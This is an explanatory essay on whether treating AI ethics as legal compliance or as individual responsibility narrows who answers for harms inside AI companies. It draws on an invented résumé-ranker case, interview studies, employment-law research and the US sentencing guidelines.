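# Whether treating AI ethics as compliance or individual responsibility narrows who is accountable inside companies

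## What accountability means inside an AI company

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly face ethical questions about whether a system treats some groups worse than others, what personal data it may use, how many errors are tolerable and who suffers from them. It has become common to handle these questions by checking whether the product meets a law, a technical standard or a company rule, or by making them the duty of particular people, such as an ethics reviewer, an employee with a concern or the customer who uses the product. Critics argue that both approaches let designers, engineers and executives avoid answering for what their products do. Defenders reply that ethics has little force in a company until a law or a named duty backs it.

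Much of this dispute is about what it means to answer for something, which an invented case can illustrate. A software company has built a model that ranks job applicants by their résumés, and it plans to start selling the model to employers next month. The model learned from the past hiring decisions of several large firms. Recruiters will see the top fifth of applicants first and can scroll down for the rest, though few will. In the last round of testing, a data scientist notices that people with long gaps in their work history rank well below others with the same skills, and that most of them are women who stopped work to look after children or parents. Hiring is a realistic example, since *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) names recruitment and credit scoring among the highly sensitive areas that AI systems have moved into.

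### Accountability and the senses of responsibility

Many scholars of AI borrow their definition of accountability from the study of government. In 2007 the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI company, the forum might be the board, a regulator, a court or an outside evaluator. Bovens had public bodies in mind, chiefly those of the European Union, and public officials often have a formal duty to report to auditors, courts and supervisory agencies. A private company owes outsiders less by default, so it helps to establish early whether any forum exists.

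The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing the résumé model's error rates is transparency. A forum can use the figures, but there is no accountability unless a particular body reads them and can demand an explanation. Asking jobseekers for their views before launch is consultation, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability because accountability examines past conduct and ends in a judgement. Consequences must also be possible, though the forum need not impose any or have the power to do so. An ombudsman who can only expose and recommend still counts as a forum if a parliament may act on the findings. Similarly, an evaluator that cannot impose fines may serve as a forum for an AI company if the board or a regulator acts on its reports.

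*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, lists the standards the forum judges by as a separate element, and treats the accountability relation as absent if any element is missing. This addition matters for companies because a forum that may apply only one legal test can apply it strictly and still leave most of the company's conduct unexamined.

English speakers also use "responsible" for some of these things and for others. The philosophers Michael Davis and Ibo van de Poel each list nine senses of responsibility, and according to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) the two lists differ. Arguments about companies need only a few of these senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) builds on a shorter taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which separates cause, role, legal liability and moral responsibility. In the résumé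 case, the data scientist who picked the training data is one of many causes of the low rankings. The product manager has role responsibility because her job includes checking that the product works. The company is legally liable if a court can order it to compensate a rejected applicant. Anyone who knew of the problem and kept quiet may deserve moral blame.

None of this settles who has to answer. A chief executive may have to account for a launch whose details she never saw, while an ethics reviewer may have a duty to look for bias but no authority to stop anything. Responsibility can also be a matter of conscience. An engineer may feel responsible for the rankings, and Bovens allows in a footnote that an official can be accountable to his own conscience. This is of little help in judging a company, because outsiders can't tell whether engineers have examined their own conduct or what they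 concluded. If the engineers answer only to themselves, no one is accountable to the applicant who never got an interview.

Blame does help identify who belongs in the accountability relationship. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that a person to blame for a harm is almost always a proper actor, and that a person harmed almost always deserves a place in the forum, directly or through a representative. They also count as actors people who did not directly cause the harm, such as corporate officers, because of their rank, ability to explain or means to pay. On this view, the women whom the model ranked low have a claim to explanations, though most of them would never learn that a model had ranked them.

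### Many hands and three other barriers

A forum that wants an explanation has to know whom to ask. When many people each contributed a part, it is difficult to hold any of them to account, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes decisions that pass from desk to desk, shaped by people who often leave before the results appear. As a result, he writes, an organisation's conduct grows out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

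Bovens describes four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable in an organisation. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor and fine it without asking who did what. It can make the person at the top answer for everyone and leave the rest to the chain of command. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. Bovens considers individual judgement morally the most adequate, but it requires a record of who decided what, which a fine on the company does not.

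In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the list for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data.

Machine learning divides the work among more people. Some define the task, others assemble the data, others train many versions of a model and pick the best by some measure, and others monitor it after release. The product may also contain a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the résumé ranker is built on one, its bias against career gaps could come from that model, from the old hiring records, or from the goal that the data scientists set, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

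When programmers call errors "bugs", they present them as a natural hazard of any large system. This excuse has become more plausible with statistical models, which always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, whose developers can say they expected any particular mistake. But as tools and norms improve, errors once considered unavoidable come to count as negligence. The excuse already fails in the résumé case, because the data scientist saw the pattern before launch.

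The scapegoat barrier arises when people say that "the algorithm" rejected someone. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. Ownership without liability is a more direct way to avoid accountability. The company keeps the rights to the software and the income from it, while customers click through terms of service that disclaim responsibility for the results.

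Researchers disagree about how hard these barriers are to overcome. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through the many people who contributed to it as a technical challenge that developers can meet, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people and systems make accountability impossible until the arrangement changes.

### The two framings and where they came from

Under a compliance framing, a company treats an ethical question as a matter of whether its product meets a law, a standard or an internal rule. For example, it might ask its lawyers whether a résumé ranker passes the legal test for discrimination in hiring, and treat their answer as final. Under a responsibility framing, the company treats the question as a matter of particular people's duty or conscience, and tells a reviewer, an engineer or a recruiter to use good judgement. Companies often use both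 framings at once.

Both framings are older than commercial AI. In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1994), the business scholar Lynn Sharp Paine contrasted two kinds of ethics programme, compliance and integrity. In her account, lawyers typically drive compliance programmes, which aim at conformity with outside rules, while integrity programmes combine a concern for the law with managers' responsibility for ethical behaviour. American firms had a strong reason to build compliance programmes. Robert Bies, in *Reducing criminal wrongdoing within business organizations*, links the compliance approach to the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 and their 2004 amendments.

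Paine's integrity programme differs from the individual-responsibility framing in whom it holds accountable. It still requires legal compliance, but it makes managers responsible for building the company's values into its daily operations. A company that passes ethical questions to a junior reviewer or to the customer uses the language of responsibility but leaves managers out. Most of the criticism is aimed at this practice, which Paine's argument does little to support.

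AI companies went through a similar history faster. From about 2018, many of them published ethical principles. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising agreement among these principles on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency. Companies then created jobs for people to apply the principles. Responsible AI teams, which go by different names, work to find and reduce harms from their company's AI products. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* quotes a 2021 study in which Bogdana Rakova and colleagues recognised this sequence from legal compliance, privacy and diversity work. High-level principles are followed by dedicated roles, and then by urgent questions about whether any of it has more than a cosmetic effect. Scholars of organisations use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it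 does.

AI governance work has still spread widely. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, in which 77 per cent of organisations reported working on AI governance. That figure covers anything from a full review process to a first draft of a policy. Ethics posts have also proved insecure, because several companies dissolved or sharply cut their ethics teams during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

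### Who decides what

Whether a framing excuses powerful people depends on who holds which power. The product team consists of the managers, engineers and designers who build a product and decide when it ships. They divide the decisions among themselves, and other departments make some too. Yoo and colleagues, social work researchers who wanted their profession to understand technology companies from the inside, have gathered the research on most of these roles. The right-hand column below shows the usual division of labour at the invented company.

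| Role | What it usually decides | In the résumé case |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Strategy, budgets, company standards and what earns a promotion | Set the launch month and the sales target |
| Product manager | Which user problem comes next, in what order the team builds features, whether a release worked | Chooses between fixing the career-gap problem and keeping the date |
| Engineers | What is feasible and what a change would cost | Estimate that a fix takes six weeks |
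| Data scientists | The measure of success, what the model optimises, the threshold at which it acts | Made similarity to past hires the goal |
| Designers | The order of screens, the options and the defaults | Put the top fifth of applicants on the first screen |
| User researchers | Whose experience the team studies | Interviewed recruiters and no applicants |
| Lawyers and policy staff | Rules for using the product and for collecting, keeping and sharing data | Check discrimination law and write the terms of service |
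| Responsible AI team | Which concerns to raise when it reviews a product against the company's principles | Writes a memo about career gaps |

Few of the people in the table would describe their daily work as making ethical decisions. But most people accept defaults, so the designer's first screen may affect an applicant's chances about as much as the model's score does. Yoo and colleagues note that a feature engineers judge costly often drops out of the plan without anyone formally deciding against it. A correction for career gaps could be lost this way, and if a forum later asked who had rejected it, the truthful answer would be that nobody had.

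Engineers and ethics staff tend to describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a concern delays a product. Smith and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management work, most of them in the United States, Britain and Canada. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards that leaders set, and they did not claim independent ethical authority. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that other teams had already dealt with ethical concerns. One interviewee said that promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so a ban on shipping was a disaster if it came without advice on how to proceed.

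In the survey, 77 per cent named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge for them or their team. This figure needs some caution because 27 per cent ticked "none" on the same list of challenges, so at least a few people must have ticked both, and only about half of the respondents gave product manager as their role. The interviews are more informative, although people whom colleagues regard as powerful have an interest in describing themselves as constrained. Even if they understate their power, it is hard for a forum to tell who should answer to it when the engineers point to the product manager, who points to the leadership and the reviewers.

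### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Cooper and colleagues read Bovens as saying that any accountability scheme must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. To test whether accountability has narrowed, it is more useful to ask who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. Consequences replace circumstances in this list because, without consequences, the actor is only providing information.

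Suppose the résumé ranker goes on sale unchanged and the press finds out about the career gaps. In a demanding arrangement, the executive who approved the launch has to explain it, and the product manager and data scientists have to explain their parts. The "who" is narrower if only the person who wrote the memo faces questions. The "to whom" might include the board, a regulator, a court and the applicants' representatives, or only an internal committee that reports to the same executive. The explanation could cover the choice of past hires as a model, the default screen and the decision not to delay, or only a single comparison between the selection rates of men and women, if that is all the rule requires. The consequence could be a fine, a withdrawn product or a lost bonus, or, in a weak arrangement, a request for better documentation.

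Accountability narrows when any of these shrinks. But a framing may also move accountability from one place to another without shrinking it. For example, a new law might transfer the duty to answer for the model from the reviewer to the head of product, who must face a regulator. The reviewer is then no longer accountable, but somebody with more power over the launch is. A short list of names therefore doesn't prove narrowing. A better sign is that a person who shaped the outcome has stopped answering for it and nobody has taken over that part.

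If nobody at the company was ever accountable for career gaps, a compliance programme that ignores them has not narrowed accountability. The critics have to show that the framing displaced accountability that existed before or would otherwise have developed. The second claim is much harder to establish, because it depends on how the same company would have behaved without the programme.

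## How a compliance framing narrows the questions asked

The way a company sorts its employees' concerns can narrow what it answers for, even if no one intends this. An employee who notices a harm has to persuade a product team with a launch deadline to spend time on it, so the employee describes it as a problem the company already worries about, such as a lawsuit, a faulty product or bad press. A concern that fits none of these descriptions tends to be put off without anyone having to explain why.

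*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes this process through interviews with the people who do the persuading. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had worked within the previous three years, on reducing harms from their company's AI products. The three-year window let the researchers include people who had lost their jobs, since layoffs were frequent in the field. They found participants through LinkedIn searches, personal contacts, online groups on technology ethics and referrals. The participants came from eight companies, of which five sold mainly to other businesses and three ran social media platforms. Eighteen of the 26 worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

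The researchers left out legal and policy staff, as well as scientists who had no dealings with product teams. The study therefore shows how compliance looks to people who use it as an argument, but offers little evidence of how it looks to the lawyers who interpret the rules or the product managers who turn requests down. Many participants admitted they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions.

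### Three ways to make a concern count

Regulation was the most effective argument for ethics work. Half of the participants described taking guidance from legal and policy colleagues or setting their priorities by regulatory risk. Laws on privacy and civil rights, some of them still in draft, had led several companies to fund whole teams, such as teams to document models or reduce bias in who sees which advertisements. Product teams plan around revenue and market share, and one participant complained that ethics work could never promise to contribute 20 per cent to the main target by the end of the quarter. Regulation turns a speculative harm into a definite cost, such as a fine or a lawsuit, which is much easier to weigh against that target.

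Participants also presented ethical problems as faults in the product. A model that works badly for one group of users is inaccurate for them, and engineers are used to fixing inaccurate models. Some participants chose this language to avoid arguments about values, while others believed that an ethical product and a good product were the same thing. Staff at social media companies looked for fairness measures that would keep people on the platform or increase their use of it.

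The quality argument is weaker when a problem affects few users. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team objected that local content was too small a share of the total to affect its main targets. By the same logic, a company could put fixing a minor annoyance for millions of users ahead of preventing serious harm to a few.

A crisis temporarily gives ethics staff more power than either argument does. During elections, public unrest or a wave of bad press, participants could change models more freely than usual. Some of these changes lasted. For example, a tool for distinguishing types of sensitive content in tense periods grew into a broader project. But a company that waits for a crisis acts only after harm has occurred. Participants working on generative AI at different companies said that staff had already known about some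 of the problems that later dominated the news, and that their companies had not prioritized fixing them.

One product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near future, and fixing it would noticeably hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". A harm that no law covers may still get attention if fixing it wouldn't hurt results much, so the people who lose most are those whose problems are lawful and can't be fixed without noticeably hurting results.

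A compliance framing can also replace one harm with another. One participant described decisions to block or alter a system's outputs when they contained certain identity terms. This lowers the risk that an offensive output will embarrass the company, but it also erases from the product the groups the company was supposedly protecting.

Staff learn from these outcomes and narrow their requests before making them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that participants scaled down projects because they expected product teams to refuse. This may be worse for accountability than an open refusal. A board or court can later ask a manager why they declined an ethics specialist's formal request for a repair, but it can't do so if the specialist never made the request.

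### Measuring a harm and repairing it

Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring harms than over fixing them. Measuring a harm rarely disrupts anyone's plans, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature the company wants to sell. One team added a fairness measure to its company's system for A/B tests, in which engineers compare two versions of a product on real users. A participant said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem.

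In the clearest example, an applied scientist's team joined the work on a major launch three months before the release date. The team was told to do its best in the time available, and the scientist summarised the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Although the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, and wanted the team's findings, the people who controlled the launch did not have to respond to them.

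The same scientist did win some arguments. On a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered exciting and saleable, but accepted more cautious recommendations elsewhere in the system. At companies with established release reviews, ethics staff could sometimes require essential changes before a launch, and some participants said senior leaders read the documentation closely and challenged data that looked cherry-picked. In those reviews, product teams had to explain themselves, at least to people inside the company.

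Many participants saw themselves as providers of information and thought that product managers should make the final decision, since managers also had to consider costs and benefits to users. The scientist with three months to work shared this view. This arrangement is reasonable if the manager then has to justify the decision to someone, but there are few signs in the interviews that this happened outside formal reviews.

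Ethics teams with little power would probably lose arguments about expensive repairs even in a company with no compliance programme. The best evidence that compliance itself caused some of the narrowing comes from three of the 26 participants, who said that much of their teams' work had moved to legal compliance, leaving projects on explainability and users' control over AI short of resources. One of them, who had worked on transparency before the change, felt that the team now served the company and its regulators at the expense of users. In these cases, legal work seems to have replaced existing work, but three accounts can't establish how often this happens.

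### What later studies add

The interviews predate the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Later research, most of it from Europe, is mixed on whether such a broad law widens the range of concerns that companies take seriously.

In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they recruited through their own networks. The participants' jobs ranged from data analytics and cyber security to marketing and customer support. Some said that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance, saw it (especially the documentation) as administrative work that distracted them from their main goals, and thought another department should handle it. Staff in non-technical roles tended to see outside suppliers or the compliance department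 as accountable.

This adds to the problem that Ahlawat and colleagues found. Even after a company has reduced an ethical question to a legal one, its departments may disagree about who should answer it. Some companies responded by forming steering committees drawn from several departments. These may help, but they can also make it harder to tell which member should be accountable for a decision.

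Financial incentives made matters worse because bonuses often depended on company objectives such as certification, which gave employees a reason to do the minimum, or even lie, to pass an assessment. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, data teams present senior leaders with options that trade profit against bias, and the leaders choose according to their financial targets. In this account, the leaders already know about the bias and decide how much of it to accept, so more measurement would not make them accountable when no one can demand that they justify the choice.

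Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, found a similar translation in a field where indifference is unlikely to explain it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who develop or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. In commercial tools for detecting forced labour in supply chains, harm to workers counted most once it had become a risk to the company, through investors, regulation or reputation. A participant who advised civil society organisations pointed out that a company can reduce its own risk by avoiding a problem, which may do nothing for the workers affected. Another participant checked data for bias and audited its sources, but this treated responsibility as quality control, addressing whether the results were reliable and not whether anyone should have collected the data.

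The study also includes a counterexample. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to help tell apart people with similar names. Frontline practitioners supported the idea, but the developers rejected it because they thought the risk to the workers was too great. They did not first have to present that risk as a danger to their own organisation. The team had set out to help these workers and controlled the tool's design, whereas the ethics staff in the American study usually had to persuade someone else.

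A small German study also complicates the criticism. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) ran a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 with eight members of the development team at an AI startup, where Jarvers was also the governance officer. The team discussed 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act and rated them by effort and impact. Developers welcomed the duty to keep logs because they already wanted a way to trace errors that customers reported. One had not realised how much the team had in common with the law. For these developers, a legal requirement became another reason to work on product quality.

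The startup's developers were much less keen on technical documentation and formal risk management, which they saw as a lot of work for the benefit of auditors. Their view is understandable, but auditors and regulators need these records to find out who decided what. A rule that engineers find tedious can therefore still strengthen accountability, provided that someone outside the team reads what they write. If nobody does, the developers are right to see little value in it. The startup's products did not fall into the Act's high-risk categories, so the team was preparing voluntarily, and people may be more relaxed about rules that do not yet apply to them.

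*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) suggests that this work is easily dropped. Practitioners in the study reported that when teams handled compliance in separate meetings, they dropped those meetings first under pressure to deliver. One participant insisted that accountability to regulators could not replace personal responsibility. None of these later studies repeats the interviews with ethics staff at large American companies, so it is uncertain how far the 2023 findings still apply.

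### The case for compliance

The defenders' strongest evidence comes from the interviews the critics rely on. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* thought the best way to get things done was to use the legal department as an arbitrator. If a single lawyer said a regulation required something, that would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The applied scientist with three months before launch had no comparable power. An executive can ignore a colleague's ethical objection with few personal consequences, but a regulator or a court can punish the company for ignoring the lawyer.

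Voluntary ethics work often fares badly without this kind of pressure. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on staff interviews and about 22 hours of meetings observed at one technology organisation in 2023. The governance team had prepared templates for assessing harms, but most project teams ignored them. One developer said she would use them only if the organisation made them mandatory. Another team completed them after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. A mandate might have made the developer fill in the templates, but teams can do that without letting the templates affect their work.

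In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) find that regulation is a powerful way to get companies to invest in responsible AI, but warn that compliance can become symbolic. Companies also have reasons besides regulation to make responsible AI a higher priority. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) conducted 16 interviews about what has led companies to do so, and found varied and conflicting motives and no method guaranteed to work.

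Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton have made the most direct argument for compliance. *Why Ethical AI Initiatives Need Help from Corporate Compliance*, written by Gesser, Yannett and colleagues while the AI Act was still a draft, argues that ethical principles rarely change a company's conduct on their own.

Principles are often too vague to decide a case. The lawyers imagine an AI tool that uses smoking as a factor in pricing life insurance. If women smoke more than men on average, they will pay more on average. The pricing is almost certainly lawful, but a commitment to avoid bias does not settle whether it is ethical. Principles also differ between companies, so executives worry that a cautious company will lose business to its rivals. Companies also often lack the expertise to balance one principle against another. For instance, testing a model for bias may require large amounts of personal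 data, which creates risks to privacy.

The lawyers' model is the fight against money laundering. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, but by their account most banks had no sophisticated process for detecting suspicious transactions through the 1970s and much of the 1980s. In 1986, the Money Laundering Control Act clarified what banks had to report and required them to maintain compliance procedures. Banks then acted quickly. They knew what the law required, their domestic competitors faced the same duties, and their compliance staff had the standing to enforce the new rules.

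The point about competition is the most persuasive. A company that delays a launch for ethical reasons bears the cost alone, while a law imposes a similar cost on its rivals. The history of banking supports a more limited conclusion than the lawyers draw. It suggests that clear law can make companies build compliance programmes, but the lawyers give no figures on whether those programmes reduced money laundering. They also work for a firm that advises companies on compliance, which is a reason to look for independent evidence but not to dismiss their argument.

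A forum can demand an explanation without a precise rule to apply, so vagueness is a weaker objection than it seems, even though a vague principle makes a poor rule. The insurer's board could ask the head of product why women pay more, whether the company considered other ways to set prices, and who approved the result. It could then judge the answer and withhold a bonus. The absence of a legal standard is no reason to excuse the head of product from answering, although the problem of competition would remain because the insurer's competitors might not do the same.

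The lawyers advise companies to concentrate, at least at first, on principles that underlie existing regulation, such as non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and human oversight. They would leave human dignity, shared prosperity and limits on workforce disruption out of the compliance programme because including them might undermine it. They say these principles should advance through "other mechanisms", which they do not name. The lawyers therefore largely agree with the critics that compliance covers fewer questions, but they think the loss is worth accepting because companies will take the remaining questions seriously.

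### Two harms in the résumé ranker

The résumé ranker can illustrate both sides. It ranks people with career gaps low, and most of them are women. At first, the product manager decides to launch on schedule without fixing the problem.

Then a lawyer reads the responsible AI team's memo. Gesser and colleagues describe a New York City law that bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless they carry out and publish a yearly bias audit. This duty falls on the employers who buy the ranker, but they will hesitate to buy it if the audit would embarrass them. They might also face claims under ordinary discrimination law. The lawyer explains this to the executives, who postpone the launch. The product manager now has to justify the original plan, and the executives may have to explain the model to customers, a regulator or a court.

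Even in this case, the law covers only part of what happened. According to the lawyers, the New York rule requires employers to measure bias and publish the result, while the pressure to repair the model comes from customers and other laws. If the engineers remove employment dates from the data and women reach the top fifth of the list about as often as men, the audit looks good. Nobody has to explain why the company treated past hires as the standard for future ones, or why recruiters see so few applicants on the first screen.

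Now suppose the data scientist had found instead that the model ranks applicants who learned the same skills in another industry far below the rest, and that this affects men and women equally. If no law that applies to the company protects people who change careers, the lawyer has no objection to the launch. The responsible AI team could argue that employers are missing good candidates, but the company measures quality by similarity to past hires, so fixing the problem would make the model look worse. A newspaper is unlikely to notice, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The company files the memo and starts selling the ranker on schedule.

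If product managers had been free to ignore such memos all along, the compliance programme left the career changers no worse off and helped the women with career gaps. The criticism is right if the head of product used to have to answer every serious concern and the company dropped that practice to prepare for audits. It is also right if executives treat a good audit as proof that the ranker is fair to everyone, and so stop listening to complaints the audit was not designed to test.

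A compliance framing puts more pressure on a company to answer for a harm when the law covers that harm, an outsider can impose a penalty, and the company must repair the harm as well as measure it. It narrows what the company answers for when legal work replaces other scrutiny or when passing a legal test ends the discussion. Companies can keep the legal pressure and still look beyond what the law requires. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest, for example, tracking how often a company approves an update even though it pushes a measure of bias past its threshold. A board with this count could ask who approved each update and why, whether or not any law covered the people affected.

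## How a compliance programme protects the firm and its leaders

A compliance programme influences which concerns a company takes up before a launch. If the product later causes harm, the programme also gives the company documents to show a regulator, prosecutor or court that asks whether it took enough care. Outsiders can read a policy, a staff training record or a signed risk assessment more easily than they can find out why engineers trained a model on past hires.

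Suppose rejected applicants sue the company that sells the résumé ranker. The company's lawyers can produce an ethics policy, staff training certificates and the minutes of a review committee. These documents can make the company look careful, even if the committee had no power to delay the launch. The responsible AI team's memo about career gaps would hurt the company's defence, because it proves that the company knew about the problem.

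Courts and regulators have good reason to give companies some credit for compliance programmes. A company that looks for bias deserves better treatment than one that never looks, and fewer companies would look if they got no credit for it. But when courts or regulators give credit because a programme exists, without asking whether it worked, a company can satisfy them without anyone explaining the decisions that caused the harm.

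### How employers' procedures became evidence of fairness

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of how this happens. She called the process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law is supposed to control help to define what it means. Her main example was American employment law, where the process took decades.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not define it or tell employers what they had to do. Employers wanted to show they were obeying the law, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another. As the measures spread, employers without them began to look negligent.

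Managers then ran the structures with their own concerns in mind. In a 1993 study, Edelman and two colleagues interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside organisations, and found that they tended to recast the complaints as personality clashes or poor management. An employee might get a transfer, but nobody decided whether the employer had broken the law. When employees did sue, employers' lawyers cited the structures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. Judges increasingly accepted this, so employers had helped to set the standard by which courts judged them.

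In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the part of the theory about judges on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Some opinions only mentioned a structure such as a grievance procedure, and others treated it as relevant to the case. The researchers counted an opinion as deferential only if the judge inferred from the structure's presence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was any good.

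Deference became more common over the 35 years and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and the judge had to rule on features of the organisation that no one could observe directly. Lawsuits over AI could easily meet both conditions, since a rejected applicant has few resources and the reasons for a model's rankings are hard to see. This is an inference from an older field of law, and courts have not yet decided enough AI cases for anyone to repeat the study.

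In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers' procedures more legal weight in two harassment cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. If the victim of a supervisor's harassment had not lost a job, a promotion or something similar, the employer could avoid liability by showing both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the victim unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. As written, the rule requires more than paperwork, but a written policy is the easiest evidence of care to produce, and an employee who avoids the complaints office out of distrust may lose the case as a result.

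*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed opinions from the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the employers' structures. Deference may not have decided these cases, however. A judge who has already concluded that the employer should win may cite its policies to strengthen the opinion, and employers with serious procedures may discriminate less. The studies also cover only cases that ended in a written opinion, and most disputes settle or never reach a court.

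The evidence for the theory is therefore strongest on how judges reason and weaker on what happens in workplaces. Structures that Edelman called "symbolic" can still do some good. Catherine Albiston, one of Edelman's co-authors on the court study, reviewed her book *Working Law* in 2019. The review, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, lists the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research. Symbolic compliance is the adoption of policies, offices or documents that satisfy a rule without changing practice or outcomes. An AI company's review committee or impact assessment does not prove it, so a critic also has to show that practice and outcomes did not change.

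### Two accounts of privacy officers

Data privacy is a closer comparison for AI, because many of the same companies, lawyers and regulators are involved. The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and in his book *Industry Unbound* (2021). He interviewed privacy professionals, engineers and others in the industry, and argued that companies were meeting vague privacy laws with checklists, training sessions and paper trails that did little to change how they designed products. Software vendors helped by selling tools that promised compliance and, in doing so, decided for their customers what the law required.

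In Waldman's account, regulators do much of what judges do in Edelman's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator, often settles cases by ordering a company to set up a privacy programme and hire an outside firm to assess it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for the two years from February 2015 and reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

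Despite the assessment, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its 2012 order, a record for a privacy case. But the settlement released the company's officers and directors from claims that they had violated the order, so they never had to defend their decisions in court. The new duties it imposed on Facebook's leaders applied only to future conduct. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because they thought the agency had let the executives off.

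Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favourable view of vague law. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. The officers said the FTC's broad power to punish "unfair or deceptive" practices influenced their work more than detailed rules did. No one could be sure what the agency would object to next, so executives needed an expert to anticipate it. This gave the officers a reason to ask whether a product would betray customers' expectations, even if no rule forbade it. Some also gained access to senior management and a say in product design.

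The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can have an influential privacy officer at headquarters and product teams that rarely think about privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to unusually successful privacy officers, who may have overestimated their own influence. Waldman also spoke to engineers, who saw how much of the officers' vision reached the product.

Both accounts also begin with a vague law, so vagueness alone cannot explain why one ends in box-ticking and the other in a powerful privacy officer. A better explanation is what companies expect the regulator to do. An active regulator might challenge a practice that nobody has challenged before, so a checklist is poor protection and the company needs someone with judgement. If the regulator accepts the same documents every year, the company can give the work to junior staff or buy software to do it. For AI, this suggests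 that a broad duty of care could widen accountability under an active regulator but produce little more than paperwork under a passive one.

### What a programme is worth at sentencing

The US sentencing guidelines for organisations, which advise federal judges on punishing companies, put a figure on the value of a compliance programme. The judge starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence or the money involved, then calculates a culpability score. That score determines two multipliers, which set the bottom and top of the range for the fine.

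Every organisation starts with five points. It gains points for aggravating facts such as a record of similar misconduct, and loses points for cooperating, accepting responsibility or self-reporting the offence. An effective compliance and ethics programme removes three points. The company must have taken reasonable steps to design, run and enforce the programme so that it is generally effective, but the programme can qualify even if it failed to prevent the crime.

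A company with a base fine of $10 million and a score of 8 faces a fine range of $16 million to $32 million, because the multipliers at that score are 1.6 and 3.2. Its score might include two points added for a recent record of similar misconduct and one for breaking a condition of probation. If the judge gives the three-point credit for its programme, the score falls to 5, the multipliers fall to 1.0 and 2.0, and the range becomes $10 million to $20 million. The programme then saves the company between $6 million and $12 million, or 37.5 per cent at either end of the range.

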